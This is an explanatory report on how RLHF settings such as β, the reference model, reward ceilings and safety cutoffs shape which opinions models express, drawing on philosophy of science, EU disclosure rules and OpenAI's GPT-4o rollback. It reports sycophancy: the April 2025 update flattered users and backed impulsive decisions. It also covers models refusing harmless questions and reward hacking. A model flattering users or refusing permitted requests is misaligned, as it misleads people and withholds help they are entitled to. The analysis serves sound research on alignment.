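On questions the training data covered, all five training paths exaggerated the data's imbalance on average, and the two that ended in GRPO exaggerated it least. Only one of the 45 individual results showed a smaller imbalance than the data. On questions the data didn't cover, the models still leaned towards the better-represented group, but less than the data did.

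The data mixture had a much larger effect than the training method. With SFT alone, Llama's agreement with Democrats rose from 0.00 to 0.99 as the data went from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. Changing the method moved the average amplification by at most about 12 points. That is still a large difference for a group that supplies 30% of the examples and might get 15% or 25% of the answers depending on the method.

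SFT exaggerated the imbalance almost as much as DPO did, even though it has neither β nor a reference model. This is probably because Liu and colleagues took each model's most probable option as its answer, so a model that had learned a 70/30 split on a question would give the majority's answer every time. When they scored the full probabilities instead, amplification fell for every path, most of all for SFT, though it remained positive overall. The ranking of the paths could change with the scoring method. How a developer picks answers from a finished model is another setting that can hide a minority view, even after training has preserved it.

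Training models to write out their reasoning before answering reduced the exaggeration, so that their agreement with each group roughly matched that group's share of the data.

The GRPO runs stopped surprisingly far short of the theoretical optimum. Liu and colleagues set the KL coefficient to zero, because the original base model was a poor reference for a model that had already gone through SFT. For each prompt, they drew the rewarded answer at random in proportion to the mixture, so the answer of a group with 60% of the data earned a reward about 60% of the time. Without a penalty, the optimal policy always gives that answer, for a score of +25.

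Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO may have changed the models so little because DPO had already made them very confident. GRPO learns by comparing eight replies to the same prompt, and when all eight choose the same option, there is little or nothing to compare. If a model picks one option 95% of the time, all eight replies will agree about two-thirds of the time. GRPO's low amplification may therefore mean that training ran out of useful comparisons partway through. It probably doesn't mean that GRPO represents groups faithfully.

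### Undoing an opinion

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues started from Llama models that already favored one party to different degrees and tried to make them neutral. Another round of SFT worked every time, using data that was between 40% and 60% Democratic. DPO on evenly split data left the models close to where they had started. DPO needed a clear majority of examples from the other party to neutralize an extreme model.

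The formula for the optimal policy, which DPO shares with RLHF, predicts this. When labelers split evenly, their odds are 1, so the optimal policy keeps the reference model's odds at any β. DPO on balanced data therefore leaves a biased model biased, while SFT on the same data trains the model to imitate the balance.

The formula also predicts that the required majority grows with β, but Liu and colleagues used β = 0.1 throughout, so they didn't test this. Their SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of their DPO runs, which probably helped SFT replace old opinions so thoroughly.

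Training paths that combined DPO and GRPO were worse at removing a lean. With SFT, then DPO, then GRPO, no data mixture in the last stage could neutralize 4 of the 11 Llama starting models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models or 8 of the 11 OLMo models. This path also amplified imbalances in its data the least, so a developer who picked it for that reason could end up with a lean from an earlier stage that is hard to remove.

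Models can also pick up opinions from data that express none. Liu and colleagues used models with known leanings to answer questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, then trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models picked up some of the same political, educational and religious leanings, including on survey questions that the larger models hadn't seen in training. This strengthens the case that data matter, but it also suggests that inspecting the data may not reveal a model's values, because an audit like that of Obi and colleagues would find nothing to flag in an arithmetic problem.

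### Experiments that change only β

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the KL coefficient (β), because SFT, PPO, DPO and GRPO differ in their data, losses and learning rates.

In one test, Bhatia and colleagues varied PPO's KL coefficient and DPO's β separately and measured how often Llama-3-3B supported a given position on three topics. With PPO, a large coefficient kept stances close to those of the SFT model, and smaller ones allowed larger changes, as the theory predicts. They plot the results without giving the numbers and tested only one model, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

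They report the reverse for DPO, where smaller values of β kept the model closer to the reference. This conflicts with the formula for the optimal policy, and with experiments by Liu, Liu and Cohan in which lowering β let DPO overturn more of a model's original rankings. The description could be mistaken, or the effect could be real and result from stopping training early. β multiplies the size of DPO's updates as well as setting its target, so a small β might slow training. However, Adam, the optimizer most developers use, adjusts for the overall size of updates and should cancel much of that effect.

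*Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026) reports a related test in which raising β consistently made the emotional tone of summaries less varied. But a summary with a flat tone can still convey an opinion, for example by describing a protest without giving the protesters' reasons.

No published experiment appears to vary β alone while measuring how often a model refuses requests. The evidence on refusals comes from experiments that changed the data, such as Meta's tests with more safety examples, or changed the data and reward together, as in OpenAI's comparison of its two test models.

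### Direction and distance

The two sides of this debate are largely describing different parts of one calculation. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) works it out for replies that agree with a user's mistake, but the algebra holds for any division of replies into two kinds. Let $q$ be the share of the reference model's replies that support some position. Let $m_S$ be the average of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over those replies, and $m_N$ the average over all the others. The optimal policy changes the share of supportive replies by

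$$\pi^*(S)-q=\frac{q(1-q)\,(m_S-m_N)}{q\,m_S+(1-q)\,m_N}$$

If the reward model scores both kinds of reply alike, the change is zero at any β. Chalkidis is most clearly right in this case, and the standard datasets that Bhatia and colleagues examined come close to it. If the scores differ, β and the reference model determine how far the policy moves. When β is large, the change is roughly $q(1-q)$ times the difference in average score, divided by β, so halving β doubles the change.

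When β is large, the data roughly determine the direction in which the model shifts, and β determines how far. This can fail when β is small, because most of the weight then goes to the highest-scoring replies, which may not come from the side whose replies score better on average.

Suppose half of the reference model's replies support a position and all of these score 1. Of the other half, 90% score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. With a KL penalty of β = 2, training raises support from 50% to 55%, favoring the half with the higher average. At β = 0.5, it cuts support to 15%, because the replies that score 3 now make up most of the output. The labels and the reward model are the same in both cases, so in this example β alone determines whether training raises or lowers support.

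This could happen with opinions if, say, most replies on one side were clumsy but a few were exceptionally well written. The reward model would score those few highly for their writing, and training with a small β would also shift the model toward their stance.

In safety data, labelers often choose between a safe reply and an unsafe one. By the formula, changing β should therefore affect refusals more than it affects opinions that labelers' choices in the standard preference data barely addressed. A developer could test this by training several models on the same safety data at different values of β and counting how often each refuses harmless questions.

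## Are these settings value choices or engineering choices?

A setting can change which opinions a model expresses and still be an engineering choice. For example, changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run, might change a model's opinions, but nobody would say the developer had taken a moral position. Showing that a setting is a value choice requires an argument that evidence and technical aims can't determine what it should be. Philosophers of science have made this kind of argument since the 1950s, though they developed it for scientists deciding what to believe.

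### The argument from inductive risk

The argument opposes the *value-free ideal*, the view that social, ethical and political values should stay out of scientific reasoning. Under this ideal, such values may guide what scientists study but may not influence the conclusions they draw from their evidence. Scientists may also prefer theories that are accurate, simple or consistent, because these *epistemic* values are supposed to lead towards the truth. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, traces the restriction on social values to the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted scientific claims to be justified by reason and evidence alone.

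Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. A scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Johnson, in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, adapts Rudner's example of a factory that makes buckles. The engineers should demand much stronger evidence that a buckle is sound if it is for a seat belt than for trousers, even if the test results are the same. *Inductive risk* is the philosophical term for the chance of being wrong when a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Douglas (2000) extended the argument from accepting hypotheses to choosing methods and interpreting data.

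The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject anything. They can report the probability that a polio vaccine is free of active virus, then let a doctor decide whether to give it to a child and a vet decide whether to give it to a monkey. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim that could be wrong. Jeffrey's defenders answer that having a degree of confidence isn't an act of acceptance.

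Johnson leaves that dispute open because most machine-learning programs go on to make decisions. The same is true of RLHF. A developer may think β should probably be somewhere between 0.01 and 0.1, but has to give the training code one number, which then affects the finished model's answers to everyone. The method of Chittepu and colleagues, which sets how heavily harm is penalized after training is finished, comes closest to Jeffrey's division of labor. It lets the developer leave that decision to someone else, who still has to make it.

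### Error costs in machine learning

Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, applies the argument to programs that sort cases into two classes. His main example is a bank that trains a model to accept or reject loan applications. The model can reject someone who would have repaid or accept someone who won't, and the bank can give each mistake its own cost during training. If accepting a bad loan costs five times as much as rejecting a good one, the bank should accept only applicants with more than an 83% chance of repaying. If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold falls to 50%. The bank can use records of past loans to help estimate an applicant's chances, but it can't learn from them how much risk it should take.

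Not weighting the two kinds of mistake is still a value judgement, because it treats them as equally bad. Karaca points out that this can be misleading when one class is rare. If 1% of patients have cancer, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but misses every case.

Biddle (2020), in *On Predicting Recidivism*, argues more broadly that developing systems to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime requires trade-offs that reflect values. The best-known such system is COMPAS, which many American judges use. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly labeled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Researchers then proved that, outside trivial cases, no system can be equally well calibrated for two groups and also have equal false positive and false negative rates for both. More data won't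 remove this conflict, so a developer has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

Karaca's account covers the parameters a model learns, given the error costs that people choose. He sets aside the settings that control training, so applying his argument to β extends it beyond the cases he covers.

### Do values reach inside the algorithm?

Johnson argues that even an ideal engineer, free of commercial pressure and personal bias, couldn't make a value-free algorithm for real-world use. The argument applies to the algorithm itself, which people often think of as neutral even when they accept that data can reflect social values.

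Johnson's argument starts from *underdetermination*: any finite set of data is compatible with many different conclusions. To reach one, a program needs assumptions beyond the data, such as a preference for simple patterns. A defender of the value-free ideal would allow only epistemic assumptions. Johnson answers that an engineer who prefers a simple model to a flexible one needs a reason, and that reason will usually refer to what the program is for and whom it will affect.

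She also argues that an epistemic preference can absorb the values of the surrounding society. Clinical trials of the sleeping pill Ambien, which American regulators approved in 1992, didn't account for average differences in metabolism between men and women. Treating all patients alike was simple, and it made the male body the standard. For about twenty years, doctors prescribed women nearly twice the right dose, and many women were still impaired when they drove the next morning.

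Sterkenburg's *Values in Machine Learning* (draft, December 2025) argues that this reasoning moves too quickly from missing evidence to social values, because an engineer can often fill the gap with factual beliefs about the problem. One of his examples is an early neural network for reading handwritten digits. Its designers built in the assumption that a feature detector useful in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts. They had good reason to believe this, based on what images are like rather than on anything about society. The philosopher David Hume asked what ultimately justifies any such belief, but if nothing can justify it, social values can't either.

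Some learning rules also have a general mathematical justification. A common rule picks whichever model in a limited class makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If the class isn't too complex and there are enough examples, all drawn independently from the same source, the chosen model will very probably be almost as accurate as the best one in the class. This guarantee doesn't depend on what the source is or who uses the rule.

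But Sterkenburg doesn't conclude that algorithms are value-free. The designers of the digit reader couldn't train their network by counting its mistakes, because the training method needs a smooth measure of error. They used the average squared error, which was convenient but not the only reasonable option. Sterkenburg leaves open whether convenience belongs in the same category as ethical and social values. He also doesn't examine the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally regard as the strongest case against the value-free ideal.

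His defense works well for the reward model, which learns to predict labelers' choices and which developers can test on choices it hasn't seen. It does less for the four settings. Sterkenburg treats the measure of error as part of stating the problem, before the algorithm begins to solve it. The four settings belong mostly to that stage too, because they determine the optimal policy that training aims at. A proof that an algorithm reliably reaches its target can't show that the developer chose the right target. (Sterkenburg admits that stating a problem and solving it are hard to separate in practice.)

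### Could the values come later?

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes the *simple thesis* that we can solve the technical problem of alignment in a way that lets people load whatever values they like later. If this were true of RLHF, engineers could perfect the method first and let society decide afterwards whose preferences to feed into it. The four settings would then be part of the loading mechanism, and the value choices would all be in the labels.

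Gabriel doubts the simple thesis because a training method may suit some moral views better than others. Reinforcement learning maximizes a total, much as utilitarians aim to maximize overall happiness. It is harder to use for a view that treats rights as limits no benefit to others can override. He presents this as a real possibility, not a proven result.

RLHF gives his doubt some concrete support. A society that wanted a chatbot's answers to match a 60/40 split in public opinion couldn't always get this by adjusting β, because of reference bias. Finite rewards and a KL penalty also can't completely rule out a reply that the reference model can produce. A defender of rights would reject Safe RLHF's limit on average harm, since harmless replies can offset a harmful one.

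Even if these are faults of particular methods, developers need to know which values they want to accommodate before they can choose among the alternatives. Soft Preference Learning comes closer to a 60/40 split, RePO penalizes each harmful reply separately, and a filter outside the model can block a banned reply. Because the choice depends on values, Gabriel keeps the simple thesis as an aim and says that the AI community may have to work deliberately towards designs that are open to many values.

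He also considers methods that learn values by observing people. These still raise the moral question, because someone has to decide which people to learn from and whether to leave out those who behave badly.

### Judging each setting

The safety cutoff is a value choice, and Karaca's argument applies to it almost unchanged. The cutoff sorts replies into two classes, and moving it trades one kind of mistake for the other. Meta's precision and recall figures show how common each kind is at 0.15 on its test set, but not which mix is best. A more accurate safety model would make the choice less important. If every unsafe reply scored 0 and every safe one scored 1, any cutoff in between would give the same result, although someone would still have had to define "unsafe" for the labelers.

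A reward ceiling can be an engineering choice or a value choice, depending on where the developer sets it. Setting it at the point where scores stop predicting people's judgements is mainly an engineering choice, although the developer still has to decide how much reward hacking to risk in order to keep real differences in quality. Setting it lower is more of a value choice, because the developer is deciding that every reply scoring above it is good enough.

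Gabriel describes moral views that ask that people have enough of something instead of as much as possible. He also mentions *quantilizers*, an idea from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for making a system indifferent among a top tier of good outcomes. A hard cap on the reward has a similar effect. Such a cap may be wise and cautious, but somebody has to decide what is enough, and that is a value choice. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues made one when they used a plain refusal as the standard for harmlessness.

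β needs a more conditional verdict. When Fu and colleagues' policy lost almost every comparison with its own starting point, it was failing users whatever their opinions, so a developer can reject that β without taking sides. If several values of β remain that give a sound model, the argument from inductive risk applies wherever replies can be right or wrong. A low β risks acting on noise and a high β risks ignoring real differences. How much of each mistake to accept depends on the consequences, and mistakes about medicine usually matter more than mistakes about style.

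The argument from inductive risk fits a question such as abortion less well, because developers have no test that would show which labelers are mistaken, so they can't count errors and weigh them. On such a question, β controls how far the larger group's answer displaces the smaller group's. Choosing β is more directly a value choice here because it means choosing how to treat people who disagree.

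For a chatbot that answers such questions, choosing β is a value choice if more than one setting of β works and the preference data favor one side at least slightly. Nobody has measured well how often both conditions hold. For an agent that operates a computer terminal, choosing β is usually an engineering choice.

The best epistemic defense of a reference model is Korbak and colleagues' idea that it serves as a Bayesian prior. Sterkenburg says that a prior has an epistemic motivation when it honestly expresses what one believes about the subject. A reference model does this fairly well for grammar and which strings of words make sense. But the share of its replies that oppose immigration reflects how often its training text opposed it and how earlier tuning changed that, not a belief about how often a chatbot *should* oppose it.

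Johnson's point about Ambien applies here. Keeping a model close to ordinary text can preserve a social pattern, such as stories in which nearly every doctor is a man, even though the choice sounds neutral.

Often, though, the reference model is the SFT model by default, and the value choices came earlier, when somebody collected the example replies. Picking a reference model is itself a value choice when the developer has several workable candidates whose replies reflect different values. Deciding when to reset it can also be a value choice if the reward comes from human preferences, because each reset gives the majority's preference more weight.

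### Does the label rule anything out?

If every number in a training script is a value choice, calling β a value choice tells us nothing. This is a fair objection to some versions of the claim. Sterkenburg cites the philosopher Z. B. Ward, who argues that it is trivial to say that values *caused* a scientific choice, since somebody's values led to the project. It is equally trivial to say that a choice with practical consequences affects things people value.

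*Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) treats almost every research decision as a value choice. It argues that a researcher can err wherever they have more than one reasonable option, including when setting parameters and deciding when to stop, and that any choice involving a trade-off aligns the researcher with some set of values.

The test used so far is narrower, because it also requires that the choice change how the model treats or represents people. Even so, a random seed could pass, because two seeds might produce models with different opinions. The test should therefore also require that the developer could reasonably have foreseen what kind of difference the choice would make. Hicks and colleagues, following Douglas, limit researchers' responsibility in much the same way.

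Developers can use the formula for the optimal policy to foresee, at least partly, the effects of β, the reference model, a ceiling and a cutoff. They have no comparable way to predict whose opinions a new seed, a batch size of 256 instead of 512, or a slightly different PPO clip threshold will favor. Seed, batch size and clip threshold are therefore engineering choices unless someone uses them for another purpose. For example, a developer would be making a value choice if they trained five models with different seeds, compared their views on immigration and released the one with the most agreeable views.

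The label also affects what counts as a good reason for choosing a setting. A developer can justify an engineering choice by showing that training was stable and the model performed well. For a value choice, these results narrow the options, but the developer also needs a reason to treat people one way rather than another, which a benchmark score can't provide.

### In what sense are the choices hidden?

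People who call these settings *hidden* value choices could mean that the developer didn't intend to make a value choice, that people didn't recognize it as one, or that the developer didn't disclose it.

Published explanations suggest that developers often didn't intend β as a value choice. *Llama 2* gives only technical reasons for its KL penalty. But published reasons are indirect evidence of intentions. Sterkenburg repeats Ward's example of a politician who owns a nursing home company and votes for better healthcare benefits for the elderly. The politician says the vote will reduce inequality, which may be a good justification, but his actual motive is money. For safety settings, a lack of intent is much less plausible. Meta trained a separate safety model and measured how many unsafe replies its cutoff caught, so its developers were clearly thinking about harm.

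People don't always *recognize* the choices. Chalkidis left Meta's cutoff out of his account of how the company ranked its objectives. But Korbak and colleagues warned about biased reference models in 2022, and others later published detailed criticisms of the KL penalty, so researchers have had several years to recognize the problem. A developer who copies a default β, or picks the one with the highest win rate, could still overlook it. Hicks and colleagues warn that researchers who consider such trade-offs only through formal methods let unexamined values shape their results.

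*Llama 2*, published in 2023, reports the values of β and the cutoff, along with the cutoff's precision and recall. It is a clear counterexample to the claim that developers don't disclose these choices. But a reader can't tell from the 0.15 cutoff and its error rates why Meta considered that balance of mistakes better than another.

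## Who makes these choices, and what can outsiders learn?

Developers mostly choose these settings by training several versions of a model, scoring each on a test, and keeping the one that does best. Liu, Liu and Cohan kept whichever β gave the highest AlpacaEval 2 score. Fu and colleagues compared reward ceilings by each policy's win rate under an automated judge. Meta's developers used held-out prompts to decide when to stop training. Anthropic's researchers decided how tightly to clamp their labels by looking at how the trained models behaved.

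Whoever designs these trials decides much of what the winning setting will favor, because every test measures some qualities and leaves out others. The people who run the trials may think they are only measuring rather than making a choice.

### A judge that hardly noticed the safety setting

An experiment by Chittepu and colleagues shows how much the test can matter. A small Llama model wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest combined reward, $r-\lambda c$, where λ sets the penalty on harm. They compared λ = 0, which ignores harm; λ = 0.6, which just met their limit on average harm; and λ = 2.

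On 1,024 test prompts, the measured effect of λ depended on the scoring method. When one model scored helpfulness and another scored harm, the scores changed a great deal with λ. At λ = 0 the replies were very harmful, and at λ = 2 they were less helpful than at 0.6 and only slightly safer. When GPT-4o mini rated both qualities from 1 to 10, the ratings hardly changed with λ.

GPT-4o mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the two separate models. It seems to have given each reply a single grade for overall quality. A developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that λ makes little difference, and might reasonably set λ to zero.

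Chittepu and colleagues recommend the separate models for this purpose. However, the group that released those models also collected the labels used to train the experiment's own reward and cost models. The separate models' scores may therefore change strongly with λ partly because both sets of models reflect the same idea of harm. Human ratings would help decide which judge is more accurate, though someone would still have to tell the raters what counts as harmful.

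Outsiders often can't tell from the company documents that Chalkidis surveyed who had the authority to set a model's objectives. He concludes that development teams choose on their companies' behalf, with little or no reflection on their right to do so.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of one such decision after it went wrong. The company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI's staff could see there was a problem, and they changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

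OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behavior. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

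A small change in weights can reverse which reply training favors. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by 1 point on the main signal, and the flattering reply wins by 2 points on user ratings. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the honest reply leads by 0.4 overall. If they are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. With an evenly divided reference model and β at 0.1, the optimal policy's share of honest replies falls from 98% to 12%. (These numbers are illustrative. OpenAI hasn't published its weights, or said whether it adds the signals in this way.)

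OpenAI's automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users both gave good results. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company relied on the positive results over the experts' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor safeguard because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users tend to approve of agreeable replies, a model trained to please them will also do well in a trial that counts their approval.

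The case is good evidence that the mix of rewards can matter, but it doesn't show how much of the change in the model's behavior came from the user ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and described no experiment that removed only the user ratings. It also didn't mention β or the reference model.

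How much outsiders learned depended on OpenAI's willingness to explain. Its shorter first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison had criticized that post as "relatively thin", but in his link-blog entry on the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), he welcomed it as much more thorough and compared it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI also admitted that its release notes for the update had contained too little information. It promised to test for sycophancy before future launches, treat behavior problems as a reason to block a launch, and describe the known limitations of even small updates.

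### What developers disclose

Developers who release their models' weights have often published the settings too. Meta's report on Llama 2 included β and the safety cutoff. Nvidia's 2025 report, *Scaling Up RL*, gives β and the reasons for resetting the reference model. Anyone can look up the β for open-instruct in its public code. The published recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 are detailed enough for Lambert to report that neither has a KL penalty.

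For closed models, outsiders usually have to rely on *system cards*, the documents in which companies describe a new model and its safety tests. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies, Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 presents reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback as the main method of post-training and doesn't mention Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022. A reader who knows the general method still knows very little about the settings. Two companies could both use human and AI feedback but choose different reference models, reward ceilings and values of β, and their models could respond to the same question quite differently.

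Closed developers sometimes disclose more about their training choices. For example, OpenAI published the rule that multiplies safety scores by helpfulness scores in training GPT-5, which reveals more about the company's priorities than the value of β alone would.

Chalkidis found that companies mostly explained how they asked people to compare replies and how they used the resulting data. They gave less detail about how they selected and trained those people, where the prompts came from and which data they discarded. He found no documentation for version 2 of Google's Gemini, and he left the French company Mistral out of the survey because its documents barely discussed alignment. He notes that even when information exists, it may be in the appendix of a 100-page document. His ten questions don't cover β or the reference model, so the survey can't show how often companies disclose those.

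### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep the technical documentation described in Annex XI. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) turns the requirements into a form. One entry, with a recommended length of 400 words, covers the training process, including the key design choices, what the model is designed to optimize for and "the relevance of different parameters, as applicable". Another, with a recommended length of 200 words, covers how and why the developer made the key choices.

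A developer could easily discuss β, the reference model and the reward rules under these headings, but the form doesn't name them. Its sample answer gives the optimizer, the loss function for pretraining and the number of passes through a dataset of human preferences, then describes the purpose as aligning the model "with human values". A developer who wrote something similar would reveal nothing about how the model trades one person's values against another's.

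The public has no right to see either entry. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can obtain them only if the AI Office requests them. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the authorities strictly need, and the authorities must keep the information confidential. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*, a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Annex XI covers documentation for the authorities and Annex XII covers documentation for companies that build products on the model.

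Those companies don't receive the entries on training choices. They can ask for any additional information they need to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer normally has 14 days to reply. A company building a medical chatbot might argue that it needs to know how the developer weighed refusals against unsafe advice. It's uncertain whether the company would get the actual settings, because developers can protect trade secrets. The Code only encourages developers to consider publishing some of the documentation.

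For the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing *systemic risk*, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) goes further. Developers must send the AI Office a report that includes the following:

- the principles the model should follow and how it should prioritize them
- the topics on which it should refuse instructions
- the safety measures the developer has taken, and their limitations
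- the reasons why the developer considers the remaining systemic risks acceptable

They must also keep a detailed description of their safety measures and a record of key decisions about systemic risk, which the AI Office can request. A safety cutoff that helps prevent a model from explaining how to build a weapon could reasonably count as such a measure, but a β that makes a minority's view of abortion disappear probably would not, unless someone could connect it to a systemic risk. The public gets at most a summary, from which developers may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety measures if published.

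Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that the description of intended behavior must include any detail that could significantly affect systemic risk. For instance, a rule against helping people build weapons should make clear whether the model may still give general facts about them. Even under Chan's reading, which is not official, the description would leave out the training settings because it covers what the developer wants the model to do, not how training rewards it. Two developers could submit the same description and choose very different safety cutoffs.

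The Code is also voluntary. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a European Commission page, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, which disclosed a lot about Llama 2, isn't on the list, and neither are DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers who haven't signed must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do.

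### Why disclosing the settings may not be enough

Even if OpenAI had published all its reward weights before the April update, outsiders would probably not have predicted the flattery. OpenAI's own staff knew the weights, had tested each change separately and still expected a better model.

This is a general difficulty with *value transparency*, the idea that experts should tell people which values lie behind a technical choice so that people can object or choose differently. It works well if the experts know those values. A developer who decides that missing an unsafe reply is nine times as bad as wrongly flagging a safe one can publish that ratio, and readers can dispute it.

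But an optimizer can satisfy an objective in ways that nobody intended. When Fu and colleagues' model filled its slides with "celestial gardens", anyone who read them could see the failure, but other failures are harder to notice. A developer might want a model to be supportive, and training might teach it to agree with users because that is the easiest way to seem supportive. A developer that didn't know this had happened couldn't disclose it. It might honestly state that it values support for users, but the statement would be misleading because the finished model favors agreement over honesty.

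This argument is strongest for complicated rewards and interacting changes, and weaker for settings whose effects the formula for the optimal policy helps us predict. Given Meta's cutoff and the scores of a few replies, we could work out which joke the rule would reward. Published settings also help people find the cause of a problem once they notice it.

To notice when a model departs from its intended behavior, people need evidence of how it behaves and a standard to compare it with. OpenAI had such a standard in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should act, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The April update therefore failed by OpenAI's own rules, and Chan cites the rollback as an example of a developer stepping in to correct such a departure. But OpenAI had no test that checked for sycophancy before the launch.

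### Publishing reasons and comparisons

The easiest improvement would be for developers to give a reason for each setting. Meta could have explained, for example, that it chose a cutoff of 0.15 because tagged prompts already received stricter treatment and it wanted few needless refusals on ordinary ones. Readers could then ask whether the tags caught most dangerous prompts. The EU form already has an entry for such reasons, so developers who complete it should have some of them in writing. Critics could check a stated reason even though it may not be the real motive.

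A developer could also publish a *sweep*, the results of training the same model at several values of a setting. For β, a useful sweep would report each version's win rate, how often it refuses harmless questions, and how its answers to contested questions divide. People could then see what the developer gave up by choosing one β over another and judge that choice by their own values.

Full sweeps are expensive, though. With five values for each of the four settings, a developer would have to train 625 models to try every combination. Changing one setting at a time would take only 17 models, but it would miss effects that appear only when changes are combined. The changes in OpenAI's update, for example, had each looked fine alone. Sweeps of small models would cost much less, although their results might not hold for large ones.

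A sweep also shows only the effects that someone chose to measure. If nobody thinks to test for sycophancy, hundreds of results won't reveal it. Outside researchers could add their own measures if the developer released the trained models, or at least let them query each version.

### Leaving the choice until after training

Developers could avoid fixing some settings during training at all. A 2024 method called *decoding-time realignment* does this for β by combining the trained model with its reference model when it writes a reply. In its ideal form, the combined policy is

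$$\pi_w(y)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1-w}\,\pi(y)^{w}$$

where $w$ sets the trained model's influence. If $\pi$ is the optimal policy for some β, the reference terms combine to leave

$$\pi_w(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of $\beta/w$. Suppose labelers split 60 to 40 between two answers, the reference model is evenly divided, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The trained model then gives the majority's answer 98% of the time. Setting $w$ to 0.1 raises the effective coefficient to 1 and lowers that figure to 60%, without any new training.

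The method mixes the two models' predictions for each next token, which only approximates the formula for whole replies. It also requires running both models and, like any choice of β, can't correct the reference model's biases.

Chittepu and colleagues' method, *Lagrangian reward augmentation*, sets the trade-off between safety and helpfulness after training. Someone chooses a limit on average harm and a small set of calibration prompts. The model writes several replies to each prompt, a search finds the λ that meets the limit, and the system uses that λ to pick among replies to real users. A company could set a strict limit for a children's homework helper and a looser one for a tool for hospital staff.

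In tests on the Llama model, Safe RLHF, which builds the trade-off into training, balanced helpfulness and safety better than these more flexible methods under both kinds of judge. Of the methods that leave the model unchanged, picking among complete replies did best. Steering the model token by token did much worse, and under the separate reward and cost models it made replies less helpful than those of the SFT model. As in Safe RLHF, the limit also applies only to the average. If real users ask more dangerous questions than the calibration prompts contain, the chosen λ may be too low. The researchers suggest recalculating λ on many random resamples of the prompts and using one of the higher results, though they haven't analyzed how well this works.

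### Who would hold the control?

With either method, the developer keeps most of the power because it trains the reward model, picks the reference model and decides whether anyone else may change $w$ or λ. A business that sets its own harm limit doesn't choose what counts as harm, because the labelers' instructions already defined it. The business may not fully control the trade-off either, since whoever selects the calibration prompts also affects λ.

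People who download an open model can change $w$ themselves if they also have its reference model. They can also set λ to zero. Users of a closed model can do neither unless the company offers the option.

Individual users could have some of this control too. After the rollback, OpenAI wrote that one default personality couldn't suit 500 million weekly users. It promised a choice of personalities and more ways to adjust ChatGPT's behavior where safe and feasible, and said it was exploring how to bring broader, democratic feedback into the defaults. Letting users choose would work well for tone, but it is less clear that it would prevent sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery might choose a flattering personality, much as users' ratings had favored agreeable replies.

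A control for β also would not let users choose whose opinions they get. A user whose views are rare both in the reference model's replies and among the labelers would gain little from raising or lowering β.

Users are sometimes the wrong people to decide how safe a model should be. Someone who wants help with a scam would set λ to zero, and the victims would have no say. Developers have good reason to set a minimum level of safety that users can't lower, even if they let users choose how the model handles opinions and style. Someone would still have to decide how high that minimum should be, and the people it protects would need some way to find out what it is.
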